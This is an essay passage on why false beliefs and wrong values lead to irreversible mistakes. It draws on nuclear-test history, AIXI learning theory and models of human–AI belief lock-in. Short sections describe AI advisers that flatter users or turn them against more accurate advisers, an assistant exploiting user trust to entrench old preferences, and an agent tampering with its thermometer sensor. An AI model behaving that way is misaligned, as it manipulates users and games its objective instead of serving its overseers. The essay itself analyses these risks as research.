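The errors in the model need not be factual, however. Each agent misjudges the value of an act, and one who knows exactly how many birds would die could still misjudge how much their deaths matter. The example of the five laboratories shows how false beliefs can lead people with good values to cause a disaster, but five laboratories with accurate data and slightly different moral views could cause the same one.

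The 41% figure also depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on one safety report that has a 10% chance of being wrong, they will all be right or all be wrong. A vote would then leave the chance of disaster at 10%.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

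P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

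Putting the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may be more reliable than medicine.

An argument can fail because its theory, model or arithmetic is wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was designed for metric units.

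Such failures matter most where the stated risk is tiny. Physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The safety case relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

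*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist who had studied whether the collider could produce a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the number mainly reflects the physicist's confidence in the argument.

When a report states a risk of 50%, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. One objection to the method is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

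The weakest part of this correction is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is also one in a billion, the correction makes no difference. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what figure to use for the collider, which leaves room for both alarm and complacency. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that if one fails, another can still hold. The collider's later safety analysis did this by arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if neither were true, fast-growing black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

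### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first nuclear explosion, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes a second worry, that nitrogen might fuse with hydrogen from water vapour. Either reaction would have killed everyone, so nobody could have corrected a mistaken belief that the explosion was safe.

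Hans Bethe, who led the project's theory division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He called the idea "absolute nonsense" in an interview with Horgan in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory, took it seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he would not have bothered to make the trip.

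Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report that Los Alamos National Laboratory later made public. They compared how fast the reactions would produce energy with how fast the hot air would radiate it away, and found that the air would always lose energy faster. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than was likely. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which worried them, but only a bomb much larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

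They did not treat their argument as certain, and they ended the report by calling further work highly desirable because of the argument's complexity and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". But they wrote this a year after the first test, and it is not clear how closely their reasoning matched the wartime version.

Compton supposedly would have called off the work if the chance of disaster was more than about three in a million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this figure to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, so it may not reflect how anyone decided at the time. The figure is still useful in the formula. If the physicists' argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw had to be below 0.3% to keep the total risk under three in a million.

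The physicists' conclusion that the bomb would not ignite the air was probably sound. They had made assumptions that favoured ignition, so a small mistake would not have reversed the result. Bomb designers also learned after the war how hard it is to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose, and a 1979 calculation at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the air and the oceans. But the designers did not have the postwar evidence in 1945, and their case rested mostly on one type of argument about a single energy balance.

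The fear of atmospheric ignition was therefore a false alarm that people corrected before the irreversible act. Every physicist involved wanted the atmosphere to survive, but their good intentions would have done little to protect it if the calculation had been wrong.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) describes as more than two and a half times what they expected. Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a false model. The designers had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, a fuel ingredient, and that reaction turned out to supply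 most of the energy.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official American history of the test, rejects the familiar story that the unexpected yield caused the radioactive fallout that harmed the islanders. When the task force running the test asked for the likely and maximum yields, the designers said the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The scientific commander, William Ogle, used an even higher figure to set safe distances for aircraft, which may have saved the crews' lives.

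A false belief about where the fallout would go caused the damage. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. The planners for Bravo relied only partly on this happening again. They also assumed that any debris falling from the stratosphere would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too thinly spread and too weakly radioactive to be dangerous. So they based their forecast on a column of debris 15 miles wide that reached only to the bottom of the stratosphere.

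They then added safety margins by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, including smaller particles than earlier studies had suggested, and widening the danger zone on each side. But the cloud spread to about 100 miles across in the stratosphere, and large particles fell from it quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was landing on uninhabited islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. The fallout exposed about 665 island residents to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, since a 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud of similar size.

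So the Bravo test supports Ord and colleagues' general argument better than their own account of the test does. The planners had allowed for a mistake about the yield, and that precaution worked. They made cautious assumptions about the fallout within one model but did not prepare for the model to be wrong. A task force scientist had also warned them in 1953 that some debris from the earlier test might have fallen from the stratosphere.

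Some of the harm was permanent. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes islands that people could not live on for years and severe health effects on Rongelap. Fallout also hit the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have worsened. The world as a whole could still learn from the mistake, and public anger helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

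Bravo was only partly a belief error, however. The planners meant to keep fallout away from inhabited islands, but nobody can know whether they would have trusted the same forecast if Honolulu had been 110 miles downwind. Afterwards, American commanders enlarged the zone closed to shipping from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles. Yet the tests went on, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium because they thought it would make the United States lose its lead over the Soviet Union. Better evidence changed the precautions, but the decision to keep testing depended on how much they valued that lead. The official history draws mainly on records that the task force kept partly to protect the government from legal claims.

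### Mistakes of omission

A false belief can also stop people from doing something they should do. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when every member of a group has a veto. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good act harmful, there is a 41% chance that someone blocks it. But the group can usually vote again later, so most of these mistakes last only as long as the false belief.

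Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Governments that delay cutting carbon emissions until the science improves avoid spending money they can't get back, but they may also allow warming that nobody can reverse. The OECD therefore says that an analysis has to count the permanent losses from both acting and waiting, and that option value alone does not determine which course is more cautious.

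MacAskill gives the example of a civilisation that wrongly concludes that nobody can settle other star systems, and so does not try. Its people might live well and never notice that anything was missing. This omission could affect their whole future, but it is not necessarily permanent. If an engineer proves them wrong after a thousand years, they can build the ships then. The expansion of the universe would have carried some galaxies out of reach, but if it removed one billionth of them each year, they would lose only a millionth of the total in that time.

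The omission becomes irreversible if the opportunity disappears before anyone corrects the false belief. Another group might claim the star systems first and defend them, or the civilisation might die out while still confined to one planet. Suppose it faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each century, which settling other systems would have removed. If the false belief lasts 10,000 years, there is almost a 10% chance that nobody will be left to correct it.

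How much would be lost if a civilisation stayed at home by mistake depends partly on population ethics, since people disagree about whether it is a loss when possible people are never born. Settling the stars too early also has dangers, because the first settlers could divide them up in a way that nobody could later change. Staying at home at least avoids that risk.

Even if the opportunity remains, the omission will last forever if nobody reconsiders the question. People who are 99.9% sure that star travel is impossible will see little point in paying for research that could prove them wrong, just as the society with a credence of 0.995 saw no point in paying for its test.

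## Why some false beliefs are never corrected

Even an ideal reasoner can, without being overconfident, keep a false belief forever if it never does anything that would produce evidence against it. This is a problem for the argument that agents tend to lose their belief errors and keep their value errors, because some belief errors are as stable as any value.

### An ideal learner with a bad starting point

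Much of the theory of ideal learning concerns AIXI, an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. It begins with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, and it updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the environments that best fit what it has observed. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for how well anything could learn.

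Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed routine, however poor. They call it the dogmatic prior, and build it as follows:

1. Pick a routine π, which specifies an action for every possible history. For example, the agent might always fish in the same lake.
2. Take an ordinary prior ξ that gives some probability to every environment.
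3. Imagine a world ν that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, its reward falls to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
4. Mix the two into a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has a weight of ε/(1 + ε).

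While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict exactly the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. After fishing in the same lake for a thousand years, the agent is still as convinced that the other lakes are dangerous as it was on the first day.

Let *h* be any history in which the agent has always followed π, and let *V*(*h*) be the average future reward it would expect from carrying on with π under the ordinary prior. The theorem is that for any computable routine π and any ε above 0, there is a prior ξ′ such that

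if *V*(*h*) > ε, then π(*h*) is the only optimal action under ξ′

The agent will never leave its routine while it expects more than ε reward from following it. The expected value of following the routine is *V*(*h*), since the routine has the same value in both parts of the mixture. Leaving has value 0 in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

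Suppose ε is 0.1, the usual lake yields 0.2 on average, and another lake would yield 1. The agent gives the hell world a weight of about 0.91, so it values a trip to the other lake at no more than 0.09. It stays where it is and gets a fifth of what the other lake would yield. Its only mistake is about the lake it never visits. It predicts its own catch very accurately, because AIXI learns the true value of what it actually does.

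Leike and Hutter concede that such a prior is unnatural, but they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also note exceptions. The prospect of zero reward forever does not deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. And in some worlds where an agent can always get back to where it was, a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent learns to act as well as possible.

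A false belief can also become permanent under a much more ordinary prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always yields a reward of 0.5, while another yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that. The agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the second action will eventually yield a reward and that it never will, and considers an early start more likely than a late one. Trying the second action at the very start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never yielding a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, less than 0.5, so the agent gives up. If the action would have started yielding rewards at step 1,000, the agent misses half the reward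 it could have received from then on, even though it made no mistake in its reasoning.

A government can be in the same position. Suppose it believes that ending censorship would cause a civil war. Every peaceful year under censorship is consistent with that belief, but also with censorship making no difference. The government can at least watch what happens to neighbours that allow free speech, whereas a single world government would have no neighbours.

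### Exploration and traps

The obvious solution is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that sets aside periods to do whatever it expects will teach it the most. Whatever prior it starts with, the average gap between the value of its behaviour and the best possible value shrinks to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls this weak asymptotic optimality and notes that AIXI does not achieve it. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to shrink to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that achieves this by exploring more when it has more to learn.

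Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out meets both, because no agent could do better from there. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take some actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger is general. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action a hundred times and then stops for good. In some possible world, which has looked exactly like the real one so far, the next attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world must do well in that one too, so it can never stop trying things altogether.
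2. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to do something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. It will keep trying that as well. It has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts, and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving a thousand.
3. With probability 1, therefore, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that it has lost the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a mental hospital that does not let patients have pens.

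The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world earns close to the maximum reward forever. If one did, an agent that found it could safely stop looking for others.

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal. He had a small chance of making a permanent mistake by never jumping, but a very large chance of making one if he jumped. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

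The theorem is about agents that must do well in every computable world, given unlimited time. People do not hold themselves to that standard, and they can learn a lot from easy, reversible experiments. But the theorem means that no general method can guarantee both that an agent will correct every false belief about what it could do and that it will stay safe while it finds out.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching, which happens less and less often as it learns. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee beat the mentor and three agents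 that explored for themselves, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps.

Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, and the method depends on a mentor who will not walk into one. Parents play this role for children, who can break an arm but are mostly kept from breaking their necks. A civilisation deciding whether to release a new kind of organism has no mentor who has done it before.

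More recent work has not solved this problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests making a relative of AIXI act at random some of the time, which would bring it close to the best possible value in the long run, but random actions can also lead into traps. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that dogmatic beliefs may be even harder to escape for agents that think of themselves as part of the world. Such an agent may treat its decision to depart from its routine as evidence that it lives in a bad world. They call safe exploration that overcomes dogmatic beliefs an open challenge.

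### Counting the same evidence twice

Some false beliefs last because nobody looks for evidence against them. A group can also stay wrong while its members collect new evidence every day, if they mistake repetitions of their own opinions for independent support. Suppose Ann tells her AI assistant that she thinks the town well is contaminated. The assistant learns from what its users say, and next month it tells her that the well is probably contaminated. Ann takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, and the assistant then learns from what she says again.

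*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, *N* agents try to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the level of contamination. In every round, each agent takes its own measurement, which contains some random error, and learns other agents' current estimates. It then averages its own measurements with those estimates, giving more weight to estimates held with more confidence.

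A trust matrix *W* records how much the agents trust each other. Its entry *w*ᵢⱼ is 0 if agent *i* ignores agent *j*, and 1 if *i* accepts *j*'s stated confidence in full. If *p* is the confidence that the agents' own measurements justify, and *q* is their confidence after listening to each other, then

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + *W* *q*ₜ

The agents get the last term wrong. Each agent adds the others' confidence as if it all came from new evidence, although part of it came from that agent's own earlier reports.

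Whether this does lasting damage depends on the spectral radius of *W*, ρ(*W*), which is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This is roughly the factor by which confidence grows each round just from going around the loop. If it is below 1, the echoes die away. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows by only a fixed amount each round, so new measurements soon make almost no difference.

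Let ν̂ᵢ,ₜ be agent *i*'s combined estimate in round *t*. Qiu and colleagues' theorem is that

- if ρ(*W*) > 1, then for at least one agent *i*, Pr[lim ν̂ᵢ,ₜ = μ] = 0
- if ρ(*W*) < 1, then for every agent *i*, Pr[lim ν̂ᵢ,ₜ = μ] = 1

All agents settle on the truth below the threshold, but above it at least one almost certainly never does. The published theorem uses the symbol for an agent's private average of its own measurements, but the proof is about the combined estimate. The private average always approaches the truth.

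Suppose 100 people talk to one AI system but not to each other. If the AI's trust in each person's reports is λ₁ and each person's trust in the AI's reports is λ₂, the spectral radius is √(100 × λ₁ × λ₂), which exceeds 1 whenever both λ₁ and λ₂ are above 0.1. So the people and the AI could discount each other's confidence by almost nine-tenths and still never settle on the right answer. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations just below the threshold, where the group's estimate approached the truth, and 15 just above it, where every run settled on a false value.

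The false value may still be close to the truth. If both levels of trust are 0.11, the lasting error is about 3% of the typical error in a single measurement. The group would have been about as accurate if it had averaged its first 13 rounds of measurements and then stopped measuring. That may be accurate enough for a question such as whether a well is safe. The error would be much worse if the early measurements all erred in the same direction, because later ones could not correct them. The model leaves this out by assuming that errors are independent.

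It also assumes that nobody ever realises the AI is repeating what people told it. Qiu and colleagues mention that the loop could weaken because people tend to trust each voice less as a group gets larger, people check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users.

### Evidence from simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then tried the loop with language models instead of equations. A hundred agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, started with opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had no knowledge beyond the agents' opinions. On all four topics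 the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two camps and were highly concentrated after 200 rounds.

The design made this result more likely. The instructions described the authority as an expert and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The agents received no new evidence, and the topics were mostly matters of judgement, so the experiment could show that opinions converged, but not that they converged on a false belief. Language models may also be a poor substitute for people here. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than the models that imitate them.

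For real-world evidence, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They removed 97,809 that looked automated, extracted more than five million concepts from the rest, and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. They then measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages tended to be in the tree, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

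Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The clearer result is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Switching might speed up the loss of diversity if newer versions had learned from people whom older versions had influenced. Among the most active 1% of users, after allowing for language, time and other differences, diversity fell with new versions on all six measures tested, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

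Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops happened. Diversity can also fall without false beliefs spreading. For example, opinions about the solar system became less diverse when people accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Other research is mixed. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found in a simple simulation that growing reliance on AI can tip people and models into a state with little diversity. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the loop "genuinely unknown", which fits the evidence so far. The mathematics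 shows that a group can lock in an error while gathering good evidence, but nobody has yet shown that AI users are doing so.

### False beliefs that pay

The agents in these models would all be better off knowing the truth, but some false beliefs last because they help the people who hold them. Suppose a town has no courts, but its merchants believe that a god strikes down anyone who cheats. The belief makes them honest, and honest trade earns each of them 10 a year. A merchant who worked out that no god was watching could earn another 2 by working on holy days. But if his partners learned of his doubts and stopped trading with him, he would lose the 10. So he has good reason not to examine the belief, and even better reason to keep quiet about any doubts if he does.

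Competition between towns may spread a false belief instead of correcting it if the belief helps people trust each other. A neighbouring town whose people know the truth, but have found no other way to trust each other, will trade less and grow more slowly. MacAskill's example of a religion that helps strangers trust each other works this way. Courts could also create this trust, and so could the true belief that cheats lose their customers.

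A belief like this might do little harm for centuries and then become dangerous when circumstances change. If the merchants' descendants also believe that their god would never let humanity perish, they may be careless with engineered viruses. The belief's long record of success would not be evidence that it holds for viruses.

### Ideas that block their own revision

Some sets of ideas, sometimes called "epistemic black holes", include an explanation for any evidence against them. Suppose some villagers are 90% sure that officials are poisoning the wells and hiding it. A laboratory tests the water and reports that it is clean. If the wells are clean, such a report has a probability of, say, 95%. But the villagers think that officials who poison wells would also control the laboratory, so they give the report the same probability if the wells are poisoned. By Bayes' rule, their credence stays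 at 90%. A clean report from a second laboratory won't change it either if they think the officials would control that one too.

This is another example of the dogmatic prior, in a form that people actually hold. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the villagers cannot use observations to choose between them. Unlike the ideal agent, the villagers may also be inconsistent. If a report of clean water is not evidence either way, neither is a report of poison, because it is equally likely (0.05) under both hypotheses. Yet most people in their position would treat a report of poison as proof. Someone could point out this inconsistency, but the villagers may dismiss the criticism if their theory also teaches that anyone who argues with it works for the officials.

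The villagers could correct their false belief by testing the water themselves. A theory can keep itself from being revised only where people depend on others for the evidence, or where no test exists. Theories about secret plots and the afterlife survive this way, but few theories about whether it is raining do.

### Rival AI advisers

AI advisers could make people much more dependent on sources they have chosen to trust. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece labelled "speculative fiction", Gooen (2025) imagines how this might fix people's beliefs in place. By 2028 in the story, different political camps use AI advisers with different worldviews. Another adviser, popular with hedge funds and a few academics, is more accurate than the rest, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. One of the political advisers becomes very good at making its users distrust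 this more accurate adviser.

The advisers bet against each other on behalf of their users, and at first the accurate one wins. The others come to agree with it about precise facts in the near future, where they would otherwise keep losing money. They also develop worldviews that are very hard to test, or in which the bets are invalid or unimportant. Short-term decisions become excellent, while opinions on everything else diverge. The advisers compete for the people who have not yet committed themselves, until nearly everyone with significant resources relies permanently on one adviser or another. People then let their advisers decide what to do with the long-term future.

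In this scenario, the AI systems broadly do what their makers intend, and nobody needs to have terrible goals. Gooen suspects that epistemic lock-in matters more than value lock-in and has received too little attention.

An adviser that gave the wrong opening hours for a shop would soon lose customers, but one that flattered its users' political views might gain some. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots that agree too readily with each user could create personalised echo chambers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that closely matches its user earns trust and gets more use. This gives it more influence, which it uses to hold the user to old preferences.

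It is less clear that the lock-in would be permanent. If an adviser was right about everything people could check, they would have good reason to believe it about the rest, and some would notice. The same 2026 paper cites research by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so persuasive AI can also get people out of an epistemic black hole. Gooen leaves open how much of an advantage honest advisers would have. For the lock-in to last, dishonest advisers would have to keep their users from ever giving honest ones a fair hearing.

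### Facts without feedback

In Gooen's story, competition corrects some false beliefs but not others. People are likely to correct a false belief if acting on it soon hurts them, they can tell what caused the harm, and they survive to try something else. A farmer who is wrong about when to sow learns within a year, but people get no such feedback about many other facts.

A false belief about the risk of a rare catastrophe may never be corrected. Suppose two countries use a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would destroy the country using it. The careful country knows this, and spends enough on safety to slow its growth by one percentage point a year. The careless country believes the risk is zero. It has a 95% chance of going 50 years without a disaster. If it does, it will be about 64% richer than it would have been with the careful country's policy,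 and its neighbours may well copy it. But 50 years without a disaster is very weak evidence that the careless country was right, because that outcome was 95% likely even if it was wrong.

Competition between countries can favour a false belief until it leads to a disaster that destroys a country. The other countries can then learn from the disaster, unless it destroys them too.

Other false beliefs go uncorrected because they harm someone other than the people who hold them. If a society is wrong about whether its digital workers suffer, the workers bear the consequences, and a rival that treated its own workers better at some expense would have no advantage. People also get no feedback on their beliefs about paths nobody takes, such as what the other lake holds or whether a ship could reach another star.

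Irreversible decisions tend to depend on facts about which false beliefs are hard to correct. People learn most reliably by trial and error, which requires being able to try again. An act that can happen only once gives no feedback until it is too late to use it. Everyday experience corrects false beliefs about harvests and shop hours, but in irreversible decisions it protects people no better against false beliefs than against wrong values.

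Scientists can also learn without feedback, by testing a theory where it is easy to test and then relying on it where it is not. Physicists did this when they used observations of stars to judge whether the Large Hadron Collider was safe. This works if people agree on a theory that connects the hidden fact to facts they can check. They have such theories for black holes and radioactive decay, but not yet for whether a digital worker is in pain.

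## How each error causes, worsens or offsets the other

Wrong values and wrong beliefs can cause each other. For example, a society that profits from digital workers has a motive to believe that they feel nothing, and if it believes this for long enough, its people may stop caring whether it is true. One error can also offset the other, so correcting only one does not always improve what an agent does.

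### Wanting something to be true

People engaged in motivated reasoning, like the governor who kept finding new excuses for withholding grain, can draw a false belief from good evidence. They accept welcome results at once and look hard for faults in unwelcome ones, so they rarely need to invent evidence.

Suppose digital workers suffer, and researchers run several studies to find out whether they do. Each study has a 70% chance of pointing to suffering if the workers suffer, and a 30% chance if they do not. The companies that would own the workers review the studies for the public. They accept every reassuring result, but find some reason to reject five out of every seven that point to suffering. The public starts with a credence of 0.5 that the workers suffer, and takes the review at face value.

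| Studies run | Credence in suffering, using every study | Credence in suffering, using the companies' review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 40 | almost 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.0002 |

With the weight and benefit from the earlier example of digital workers, the public should refuse to create them unless its credence falls below 0.05. After ten studies it would still refuse, but after forty it would agree. More research makes the public more wrong, and the companies' greed has caused a belief error among people who want the right things. The public could protect itself by finding out how the companies chose the studies.

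People often want this filtering done for them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites an estimate that fake news makes up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. It attributes most false political beliefs to people wanting to hold them and looking to the media for good justifications. But the media can do harm without fake news, since none of the studies in the example was fake and the public still ended up with a false belief.

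Some people hold a belief to show loyalty. A party member can't show it by believing that water is wet, because her opponents believe that too. A belief that outsiders find absurd is a better sign, since she gives up their respect by holding it, so evidence against the belief can make it more attractive. She also loses little by being wrong about a question that millions of people decide together.

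People can come to believe what they at first only pretend to believe. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some Nazi party members were only moderately antisemitic at first. They expressed more hatred than they felt because it helped their careers and dissent could be deadly, and they may gradually have started to believe what they were saying.

Wei Dai argues that such mistakes are not "innocent", so information alone may not fix them. People whose standing depends on a belief will protect it from correction, which someone who is merely misinformed has no reason to do. In the past, believers showed their devotion by going to church constantly and refusing to talk to sceptics. Dai worries that people will seek status by asking their AIs to lock in their beliefs.

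Dai guessed that failures of deliberation could destroy more than half of the future's potential value. In an exchange with Dai, another researcher guessed a loss of 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from harder ones. They disagree mainly about whether people eventually give up bad ideas. Dai thinks that good habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest and competition, and might drift like fashions in clothing once competition ends. The other researcher sees little evidence of permanent decline, and Dai admits having no direct evidence of it.

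Motivated reasoning has limits, because people who want power need accurate beliefs about how to get it. According to Althaus and colleagues, fanatical regimes have often allowed honest inquiry in fields such as weapons research while enforcing dogma elsewhere. The false beliefs likely to last longest are therefore those that harm the rulers least, such as false beliefs about their victims.

### Wants that outlive their reasons

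Suppose poisonous algae make the shellfish in a bay deadly, so the nearby village bans eating them. Parents teach their children the ban but do not always explain it. If half of the parents who know the reason pass it on, about 3% of the villagers will know it after five generations. The rest will think shellfish are unclean and want nobody to eat them.

If the algae had disappeared in the first generation, a test showing that the shellfish were safe would have ended the ban. Five generations later, the same test gives only 3% of the villagers a reason to change their minds, because the others now value avoiding shellfish for its own sake, and not as a way to stay safe, as their ancestors did.

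Such a change can also be for the better. A merchant may start keeping her promises because it is good for business, and end up keeping them even when nobody would find out if she broke one.

A false belief may last only a century and still leave behind a hatred or a taboo that no longer depends on it. Correcting the belief then comes too late to prevent that, even though nobody has done anything irreversible in the meantime. This weakens the argument that belief errors are less dangerous because people tend to correct them.

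### When the object of a value does not exist

Learning the truth can also leave an agent unsure what it wants. If an AI system adopts a new ontology, meaning a new model of what the world contains, its original goal may make no sense in that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

Correcting a wrong belief can leave an AI system unable to work out which states of the world it prefers. In one example, a system learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all, so it can no longer tell which states meet its goal.

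The system could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its model of the world changes. AIXI, the ideal learner that maximises a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers wanted a warm room, and the system might tamper with the thermometer instead of heating the room.

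The alternative is to translate the old goal into the new model. Let φ(*i* | *s*) be the probability that state *s* in the new model corresponds to state *i* in the old one. The utility of *s* is then

U_new(*s*) = Σᵢ φ(*i* | *s*) × U_old(*i*)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations between the old and new models that let each reproduce the other's predictions. A program takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly. It then does the same in the reverse direction, compares what each model predicts the agent will see, and adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

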